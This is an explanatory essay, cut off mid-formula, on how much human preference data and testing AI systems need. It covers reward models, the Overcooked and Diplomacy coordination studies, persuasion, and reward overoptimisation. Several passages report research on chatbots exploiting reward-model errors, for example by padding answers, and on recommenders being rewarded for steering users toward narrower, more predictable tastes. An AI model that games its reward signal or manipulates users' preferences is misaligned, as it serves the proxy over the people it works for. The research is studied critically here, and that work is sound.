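# How much data and testing AI systems need to predict human preferences

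## What does it mean for a machine to predict what people prefer?

Preference prediction means estimating, from records of what people have said or done, which of several options they will like best. Search engines and recommendation services have relied on it since around 2000, largely by counting clicks. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use it to train models to produce the kind of answer that people tend to approve of. How much data developers need depends heavily on what they want to predict and why.

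The need to predict preferences is greatest in socially engaging systems, meaning AI systems whose success depends on how people respond to them. A program that calculates the load on a bridge is not one of these, because it can be right even if nobody likes the answer. The four main kinds are recommenders, chat assistants, companions and persuaders. A recommender picks which posts, videos, songs or products a user sees and in what order, and it fails if everyone ignores it. A chat assistant answers questions and helps with tasks. A companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company. A persuader tries to change what someone believes or does, for example by arguing for a candidate or asking for a donation. Many products combine these roles.

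XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in May 2014, is a well-documented early case. Its developers, Zhou, Gao and colleagues, write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that they wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with it. They measured success by expected conversation turns per session, the average number of turns between the user and the chatbot in one sitting. They averaged this over millions of users and, typically, one to six months, because a chatbot can easily prolong a single conversation with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people come back to a bot that talks that way. The team tried out new components in A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a system and compare the results.

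Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft report that the first generation of their own chatbot, XiaoIce, averaged 5 turns per session. By July 2018 the sixth generation averaged 23, while conversations between humans averaged 9 in the team's user study. They also report over 660 million "active users", but they define these as subscribed users, so the number who talked to XiaoIce in any given month may have been much smaller.

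Conversation length evidently did not quite match what the designers wanted for their users. They worked to make conversations longer, but according to the same account, they also put a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health. The longest text conversation in the logs ran for over 29 hours and 7,151 turns.

### Choice, stated preference and endorsed preference

"Preference" can mean what people choose (their revealed preference), what they say they prefer (their stated preference), or what they would stand by after thinking it over (their endorsed preference). Economists have traditionally trusted choices most. The usual reason, which Stafford gives in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, is that people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger every time.

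What people choose and what they say they like can both differ from what they would want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finds that she has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Suppose the host asks whether she likes them, and she politely says they are delicious. If she stopped to think, she might want the host to move the bowl to the other side of the room, but a host who relies on her behaviour or her answer will refill it. If the bowl held salad, refilling it might be exactly right, even though the guest's behaviour would look the same.

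Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a feed. With probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, and she moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that her reflective side still has something to gain from more. If p is zero, longer sessions indicate a higher q and so a happier user. If p is above zero, sessions also get longer when p rises, and she may have preferred to spend the extra time elsewhere. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these cases apart, even if its only goal is her welfare. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

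Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, looked for a gap between people's actual and ideal preferences in an experiment with news articles. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various articles, and trained one predictor on each set of answers. They then ran both predictors on 6,488 new participants. The predictors disagreed for 2,504 of them, where one might recommend a paternity scandal and the other tips on personal finance. Among these participants, 52% of those given the "actual" recommendation chose to read it, compared with 40% of those given the "ideal" one. The "actual" group also enjoyed the article more, but they felt less well off for having read it (3.20 against 3.91 on a seven-point scale) and thought their time was less well spent.

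This is good evidence that people's choices differ from the ideals they profess. It is weaker evidence about endorsed preference, because an "ideal" is still an answer to a survey question, and some people will give the respectable answer. Stated preferences have this weakness in general. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) points out that answers depend on when people are asked and whether the question presents an option as a loss or a gain.

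People's choices are also an unreliable measure of their preferences, because they can depend on the default setting. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes on a post. When people had to switch the setting on themselves, 0.72% did. When Meta switched it on for them, 35% left it on. The share of people who prefer hidden counts is unlikely to have risen almost fiftyfold because the default changed.

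Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe an endorsed preference as a preference about one's own preferences. Their example is a guilty pleasure, such as enjoying a film and wishing one didn't. They argue that a recommender that changes a user's tastes can count as having done so with her approval only if someone finds out what these second-order preferences are. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) are more sceptical, and in *Like It or Not* they dispute the common view that recommenders are justified because they estimate and serve users' preferences. Nearly all the records developers hold are of choices or statements, so they have to infer any other kind of preference.

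### Explicit and implicit feedback

These records, called preference data, come in two forms. Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up, or a comparison, in which someone picks the better of two options. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers treat as a sign of preference, such as watching a video to the end, replying, or returning the next day.

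Users rarely give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 1–3% of chatbot users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and other work in which frequent requests for feedback lowered satisfaction. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart, the "Love" reaction, to a message, but only about 0.1% of messages get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls these reactions implicit, but a user who picks a heart from a menu is deliberately giving a judgement. Hearts are concentrated in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation, so they are a poor sample of what people use the assistant for.

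One common way around the scarcity is to show a short survey to a random sample of users. This yields few answers, but they don't come only from the people who readily press feedback buttons. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, report that the answers depend heavily on the wording. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different answers, and on a five-point scale it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5.

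The other way is to pay people to compare answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A typical labeller sees two answers side by side and marks which is better and by how much, though developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. Both answers may be wrong, so the winner isn't necessarily good. Labellers also follow the company's written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that labellers' judgements may not match the priorities of ordinary users.

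Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes almost no effort to collect once people are using the product. To teach XiaoIce to comment on users' photos, its developers assembled 28 million images with six comments each. They computed the ratings for the better comments from how often users had followed them up, so they didn't have to ask anyone for those ratings. But this kind of feedback doesn't show why people behaved as they did. A comment that annoyed people into replying would have scored as well as one that charmed them. Engagement, meaning how much people use a system, has the same limitation, whether it is measured in time spent or messages sent.

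Still, readers' behaviour contains information that the text of an answer lacks. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers, using webcams to track gaze. A predictor given only the text picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised that to 64%. Mouse data helped most with long answers, where readers have to scroll.

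Users' typed replies fall somewhere between the two forms. Someone who writes "no, I meant the other file" does so on purpose, but to get a better answer rather than to rate the last one. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to improve models with such remarks and saw a gain on short test questions but none on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers score the results. In their tests on real conversations, a large model that saw the user's remark fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% when it did not see the remark. Yet when only the answer written with the remark had fixed the problem, a second language model acting as judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time. I would treat these percentages with some caution,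 because the automatic check behind them agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Developers cannot ask a person about every sentence a chatbot might produce, so they train a reward model on preference data to give each output a score that predicts human approval. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of text. To train it, developers show it a question with two answers, one of which a person preferred, and adjust it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher score.

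To do this they need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) traces to papers by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the prediction. With a gap of 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With a gap of 1, it gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. In a ranking of language models on marketing tasks, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) gave the top model a score of 0.18 and the bottom one −0.27. That gap of 0.45 means people would prefer the top model in about 61% of direct comparisons, a fairly modest lead.

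Training uses the formula to work out scores from people's choices. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gives the standard penalty for each comparison as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If the preferred answer scored 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores were equal, it is 0.69, and if the preferred answer scored 1 point lower, it is 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, and the comparisons that the model got badly wrong have the largest effect on the adjustment.

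Developers use the finished reward model to tune a chatbot and to forecast, before release, how users will react to a new version. To tune their chatbot, Han and colleagues had it write four answers to each prompt, picked the one with the best score, and trained the chatbot towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They trained their reward model for hearts on a million single replies, each labelled for whether the user had given a heart, rather than on comparisons. For picking the best of four answers, the scores only need to be in the right order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) makes this point in arguing that the Bradley–Terry formula is not indispensable. In both uses, the score remains an estimate of approval, and a chatbot can learn to raise it in ways that don't benefit users.

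When developers pool comparisons from many people, the formula also can't distinguish individual uncertainty from disagreement between people. A 73% preference for A could mean that everyone leans towards A but wavers, or that 73% of people always want A and the rest always want B. The pooled scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, a system that always chose A would give 27% of people the wrong answer every time. Such differences between users are common. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is correcting the chatbot for herself, not for everyone who asks about pasta. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort users' complaints and corrections, it classified 47.9% of them as ones that should apply to all users who ask the same question.

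### Three purposes for the data

Developers therefore have three separate tasks: learning what people prefer on average, learning what one person prefers, and testing whether a change to a system works or does harm. They count the data for each in a different unit.

| Purpose | Typical question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average preferences | Which of these two answers do most people prefer? | Comparisons |
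| One person's preferences | Which answer does this user prefer? | Observations per person |
| Testing a change | Do users fare better or worse with the new version? | Users per group |

Comparisons, observations and users are different units of data, and a count of one can't be converted into a count of another. Ten thousand comparisons from ten thousand people can give a precise estimate of the average preference but very little information about each person. With ten thousand observations of one person, developers can learn that person's preferences well but very little about the average. When they test two versions of a system, developers count users because they assign each user to one version, and a thousand messages from the same user are far from a thousand independent trials. If the outcome is retention, the share of users who come back after a fixed period, each user supplies a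 single yes or no, however many messages they send.

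## Why do these systems need data from real people?

Programs that play chess or Go can become stronger than any human without studying human games. They can learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play) because the rules determine who won. Developers can run millions of games, paying only for computing, and every game ends with a correct score. No rule determines whether someone will like an answer, a song or a joke, so developers have to get that score from people, either directly or through a reward model trained on their judgments.

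These systems also need data from people even when the score is known. A system that works alongside people has to fit in with what they do, and there are often several equally good ways to do a job together. Researchers have studied this with cooperative games, where the rules supply a score. If a program plays well with copies of itself but badly with people, the problem must be in how it works with them.

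### Learning to cook with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. The team trained some agents by self-play, and others in a small population that played with each other. For a third kind of agent, they recorded people playing together, kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens, and trained a model on half of those games to imitate the players' moves. The agent then practised with this model.

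Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but had picked up rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where either direction works, they usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

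Rigid habits do less damage in Go because the players are opponents. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to illustrate that a program that assumes perfect play is safe against an opponent but can do terribly with a partner. In the competitive game, the program picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that earns 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but it gets only 1 if the partner blunders.

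The imitation human was crude. It sometimes got stuck walking into things, and it predicted the people in the study much less accurately than it predicted a simulated player. It helped anyway, which suggests that a little human data can help a lot when the task is small. The team thought it unlikely, but possible, that the imitation might have helped only because its erratic behavior showed the agent a wider range of situations.

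Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that a varied set of simulated partners could replace much of the human data. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained copy of each. They then trained a new agent to cook well with all 96. The different starting points produced partners with different habits, and the early copies stood in for beginners.

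In their study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent that had practised with a model of human players. People also preferred the new agent to that one, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). When the researchers left out the clumsy partners, which were untrained and half-trained copies, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7.

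This is a counterexample to the idea that a program must learn from people to work with them. It is weaker evidence that human data are useless, because the rival agent's model of human players was trained on half of only five recorded games per kitchen. The team also still relied on people. They used a second model of human players to choose the number of training partners, and they paid the 114 participants an average of $10.74 each, or about $1,200 in total, to test the method.

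Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs "a known and fixed reward function" to score the task, and that it may produce poor partners if this score doesn't match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which players can make onion soup or, with many extra steps, tomato soup. Agents that practise only with efficient partners see only onion soup. When such an agent plays with someone who dislikes onions and is collecting tomatoes, it ruins the soup. More practice with the same partners would not fix this, because the score doesn't reflect the person's preference for tomatoes.

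Later work has mostly looked for better practice partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on either simulated or human games to generate new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and reports better results than earlier methods. Researchers still test the finished agents with people, including 73 in the 2026 study and 40 in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025).

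### Alliances in Diplomacy

Overcooked has six possible actions at each step. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders each turn. Only one player can win outright, but it's hard to win without allies. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to cooperate through their moves. For example, one player might support another's attack, but this only works if both have written matching orders.

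In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) at Meta used the same self-play method to train a program, DORA, on two-player and seven-player versions of Diplomacy, without any human games. In the two-player version, which is purely competitive, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games. In the seven-player version, one copy of DORA played against six copies of a program based on human games. It scored 11%, when an equally good player would score a seventh, or 14.3%.

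DORA had learned a style that worked very well among players who shared it. One copy of the human-based program scored only 1.1% among six copies of DORA. Even when two versions of DORA were trained in the same way from different random starts, each scored only between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other. A program that started from human games and then improved through self-play scored 36% among the human-based players, far more than DORA did.

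Starting from human games is not enough by itself, because self-play gradually pulls a program away from human habits. The next program from Meta, Diplodocus, had a built-in restraint. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had it choose moves to maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

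The distance measures how far the program's probabilities for each move differ from those of a model that imitates people. With a large λ, the program plays much as people do, while with a λ close to zero it plays for points and largely ignores human habits. When planning its moves, Diplodocus treated the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ but usually used a very low value itself, so it could plan for human-like play from others without copying their mistakes. The penalty for drifting in chatbot training works in much the same way.

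In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans, who didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. The margins of error are too wide to say that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is large.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play cannot guarantee good cooperation with people, even with infinite computing power. Language is their clearest example. Nothing steers two programs that learn to communicate by playing with each other toward English, so they may develop a code that no one else can understand.

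Cicero, Meta's program for the full game with conversation, therefore relied on human language as well as human moves. Its developers had about 40,000 recorded games with dialogue, containing nearly 13 million messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. For the version without talking, Paquette, Lu and colleagues had already assembled more than 150,000 human games, as described in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). That is far more than the dozen or so games per kitchen that helped in Overcooked. The studies used different methods, so the ratio means little, but it makes sense that people's habits take more data to learn when there are many more things they might do.

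### Observing people and intervening

Before developers tune a language model to users' preferences, they train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of that text was written by people, and it includes reviews, arguments, love letters, complaints and advice. A model can learn from it what a polite refusal sounds like, which jokes tend to offend, and what people commonly say when they are lonely. This text is also human data, and it is a large part of why a new chatbot can hold a conversation before anyone has used it.

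Text mostly records what people chose to write, so it contains little about readers who got bored halfway through or who agreed with an argument and never said so. It also can't contain reactions to messages the new system hasn't sent yet. A developer can sometimes guess those reactions from similar cases, but can check a guess only by sending the message.

Even a complete record of past messages and reactions can mislead. Suppose a charity sends long letters to its regular donors and short ones to strangers. In its records, long letters will be followed by larger donations, and a model trained on those records will predict donations quite accurately. But the charity can't conclude that strangers should get long letters, because the regular donors might have given just as much in response to a postcard. To find out how length affects donations, the charity has to choose at random who gets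 which version.

In observational data, whatever led someone to receive a message may also explain how they reacted to it. In an experiment, the researcher breaks that link by deciding who receives which message. Observational data is often enough to predict what people will do next, but predicting what they would do if the system behaved differently usually requires some intervention, or a strong assumption instead.

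The Overcooked experiments ran into this problem. The recordings were of people playing with other people, so they couldn't show how anyone would adjust to an inflexible agent. In a cramped kitchen, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The imitation human didn't learn during a game. Carroll and colleagues suspected this was one reason the self-play agents did less badly with real people than in simulation. They suggested regularly recording people with the latest version of the agent and retraining the imitation human on those recordings.

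Chatbot developers do something similar when they ask labellers to compare two answers from the current model. This is a kind of intervention, though a narrow one, because the labellers are reacting to the system's own output. It shows which answer someone prefers after reading both, but not whether they follow the advice or come back next week.

### Is practice on people cheap or expensive?

People who worry about persuasive AI disagree about how easily developers can get this sort of practice. Some of them think engagement and persuasion suit machine learning unusually well. A conversation takes minutes, and by the end a developer can see whether the user stayed, agreed or bought something. Even waiting a few days to ask what the user believes is much quicker than waiting to see whether a business plan succeeds. Developers can also use skilled human persuaders as examples for the system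 to imitate. Asking labellers whether an explanation convinced them is easier than finding experts who can tell whether it is correct.

The opposing view is that current models get almost no practice at influencing people. They learn from text and reward models, which can teach them what someone is likely to say or want, but not how to change that person's mind. To give them practice, developers would have to hire many people or find a substitute, such as having models try to persuade each other. Hiring would be extremely expensive, and the substitutes might well be poor. If so, even very advanced systems could remain socially clumsy, unless general intelligence makes up for the lack of practice or they can persuade people by knowing more.

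In the Overcooked study, Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps. People in the study played at 300 steps a minute, so one person would have to play non-stop for more than six years to provide that much practice. At the rates the researchers paid, this would cost about $1.8 million for a single agent in a simple cooking game. A pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge and may need far fewer trials, but each trial takes longer in a conversation.

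A developer with a popular product pays almost none of this cost, because users give the model practice by using the product, as they did for XiaoIce and Meta AI. The claim that models get almost no practice on people is therefore too strong, at least where companies train them on their own users' reactions. For a start-up or a university lab without users, the estimate of high costs seems about right. The record of self-play in Diplomacy gives some reason to doubt that simulated users can make up for the lack of real ones.

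However, having users helps a company much more with engagement than with persuasion. Its logs show whether someone kept talking, but rarely whether they changed their mind. A few users write "you've convinced me", but some of them are just being polite, and most people whose views shift don't say so. To measure a lasting change in belief, the company would have to survey people before and after the conversation, along with a comparison group who had a different conversation. This would cost the company far less than it would cost a university, but the data wouldn't come free from ordinary use. The optimistic view that training will be easy therefore fits companion chatbots and recommenders better than it fits systems built for political persuasion.

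AI systems can persuade people despite a lack of practice. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the systems' advantage to how much information they can produce and how fast. After coaching, human experts could match a system limited to human writing speed and length. This fits the idea that knowledge can make up for limited social skill, but it doesn't show how much practice would improve the systems.

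### Why developers have to keep collecting

People's tastes change as they grow up, have children, change jobs and get tired of songs, so a record of what someone liked ten years ago may no longer be accurate. A game of Go from ten years ago is still a valid example because the rules stay the same. New slang and new films also appear, and a model trained on last year's data has no record of how anyone reacted to them.

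Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured how fast text loses its value for training a model that predicts the next word. After seven years, 100 megabytes of text was about as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. If the decline is steady, that is a loss of about 9% a year. They also argue that adding old data can make a model less accurate, so a company with a modest amount of recent data can sometimes do better than one with a huge archive. Predicting preferences is a different task, and the rate surely varies. Judgements about whether an explanation is clear, for example, probably stay useful for longer than records of which songs people skip.

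The system can also change the tastes it is trying to predict. Someone shown chess videos for a week may become a chess fan, and then the recommender's prediction that she likes chess is correct partly because of what it showed her. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) examines this problem. Training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement rewards it for moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, even if the developer doesn't intend this. If users with narrow, predictable tastes are easier to keep engaged, training will favour recommendations that make tastes narrower.

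Before a recommender is released, Carroll and his co-authors propose estimating how it would change users' preferences. They train a model on past interactions to predict these changes, and compare them with how preferences might have changed without the recommender. In their simulations, a recommender penalized for moving preferences away from where they might otherwise have gone could avoid manipulative behaviour and still engage users. These results show that the incentive to manipulate exists and that a penalty can counter it, but because the users were simulated, they don't measure how much real recommenders change people.

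Measuring how a recommender changes real users' tastes would take data that many companies lack. A recommender's logs record reactions only to what it showed, so they provide little evidence of the tastes users might have developed with a different recommender. To find out, the company would have to keep some users on a different version, or on none, long enough for their tastes to diverge.

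## How many comparisons does it take to learn what people prefer on average?

A few thousand comparisons can be enough for an initial reward model, but each further improvement takes far more data than the last. How many more comparisons are worth collecting depends on how consistently people answer and how strongly the developer then optimizes the chatbot to score highly on the reward model.

### What one comparison is worth

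A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who compares two responses can only pick A or B, so one comparison carries at most one bit. It carries less if she might have picked the other response on a different day.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

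To turn this into bits, suppose each person has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability p. She agrees with herself if she makes the usual choice twice or the unusual one twice, so her rate of self-agreement is p² + (1 − p)². This equals 68% when p is 80%. The information in one comparison is then

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 0.28 bits

so it takes between three and four comparisons to learn as much as one perfectly reliable answer would provide. The same calculation gives about 0.38 bits for a strong preference and 0.13 for a slight one. These are rough figures, since 75 comparisons from ten people leave a margin of error of at least ten percentage points on the 68%.

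People may be more consistent in other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. But they rated the form and meaning of the responses, which may be easier to judge consistently than preferences.

Developers need more comparisons when preferences are closer to evenly split. If 61% of people prefer one chatbot to another, about 160 comparisons give a developer an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level. If only 51% prefer it, the developer needs about 20,000, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the lead.

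### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Developers can save a lot of comparisons by choosing pairs carefully. A set of 100 answers has 4,950 possible pairs, but if the judges are perfectly consistent, most of those pairs don't need to be compared to rank the answers from best to worst. If A beats B and B beats C, the developers already know that A beats C.

There are 100! possible orders of 100 options, or about 10¹⁵⁸. Each comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so finding the right order takes at least 525 comparisons. A standard sorting method, which merges short sorted lists into longer ones by comparing only the items at the front, never needs more than 573. The number of well-chosen comparisons needed to sort n options grows roughly as n log n.

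Drawing pairs at random is much less efficient, because some pairs repeat before others appear. It takes about 45,000 random draws, on average, to see all 4,950 pairs at least once. A ranking strictly requires only the 99 pairs of items that are next to each other in the ranking, since no other comparison can settle which of two neighbours is better. But finding all 99 still takes about 25,600 random draws on average. Both numbers grow as n² log n for n items. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) gives the same rate for learning a ranking from binary comparisons.

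Mohsin and colleagues avoid much of this by having a language model score each option directly. They had eight attempted solutions to each of 450 mathematics problems, so they needed 3,600 scores instead of the 12,600 comparisons required to cover every pair. People find it harder to give consistent scores than to say which of two answers is better, which is why developers ask them for comparisons.

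People don't always judge the same pair the same way, so a developer has to ask about close pairs more than once. A single wrong judgment early in a sort can put an option in the wrong half of the list. Sorting also ranks a fixed list, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, based on what they have in common with answers that people have compared. Which pairs are most useful then depends on what the model still has to learn.

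Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common way of collecting comparisons. The developer generates N answers to a prompt, has a judge pick the best, and pairs it with one of the others. With a larger N, the winner is further ahead of the typical loser, so each label is more informative. But nearly all the comparisons then involve outstanding answers, so the model learns little about how to rank mediocre ones. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful.

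### How much data developers have collected

Companies publish little about the preference data they buy. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. The largest recent human datasets that developers have released for their models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, and one of these, HelpSteer2, has only about 7,000 comparisons. Expert judgements are scarce too. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 experts to judge 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair.

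Researchers who want more data than they can pay for often use votes on public forums, or replace human judges with a large reward model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs from forums for *WorldPM*. Askell and colleagues (2021) also trained on forum votes, but had only about 5,000 human comparisons for the next stage of training. Both main studies of how much preference data helps used a reward model as the judge: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

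| Year | Dataset | Size | Who gave the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Askell and colleagues, second training stage | About 5,000 comparisons | People |
| 2022 | Gao and colleagues | 100,000 comparisons | A reward model with 6 billion parameters |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 comparisons | Trained annotators |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | 15 million pairs | Voters on StackExchange |
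| 2026 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 5,651 pairs, three judgements each | 16 experts |
| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 972 comparisons, plus 75 repeats | People judging answers to their own questions |
| 2026 | Aouad and colleagues | 300,000 comparisons | A reward model with 70 billion parameters |

Each forum pair consists of two replies to the same question with different vote totals. The voters may not have read both replies, so the pairs are not comparisons in the strict sense.

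Comparisons also go out of date as the chatbot changes. Lambert explains that developers get the most from comparisons of answers by the current model or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. So developers buy data in batches and retrain the model between them. Meta did this in 14 stages for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. Teams often throw out a larger share of the early batches, while they are still correcting the instructions to labellers, so a company can pay for many more comparisons than it uses.

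### Overoptimisation

More data makes a reward model more accurate, but it never matches human judgement perfectly. If a developer optimises a chatbot heavily enough for the reward model's score, the chatbot starts to exploit the model's errors. For example, if the reward model has learned that longer answers tend to be better, a little optimisation produces fuller answers that people like, but too much produces padding. The score keeps rising while people's actual approval stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

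Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure this carefully. Asking people to judge the chatbot at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team used these labels to train smaller reward models (proxies) with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

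They needed a measure of how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, if the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the tuned model gives it with probability π(y), then

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and rises as the tuned model favours answers that were rare before tuning. If a model that gave two answers equally often now always gives the same one, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. (Logarithms from here on are natural, so the unit is the nat.) Generating N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

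For this best-of-N method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The gain at first rises almost in proportion to d, then peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. The team fitted the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. A similar formula, with log d in place of the second d, fitted reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself instead of filtering its answers. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

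Part of the shortfall comes from luck. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and the errors vary as much as quality does. On average, only half of a high-scoring answer's apparent advantage is then real, and the rest is luck. But such errors would only slow the gain in true quality, not reverse it. Because the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that at least some of the proxies' errors must be more harmful than independent noise.

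They also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially. In their setup, penalising the chatbot for drifting from its starting point, as many developers do, worked no better than stopping training early.

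Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, proposed one in 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

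√(min{log M, K})

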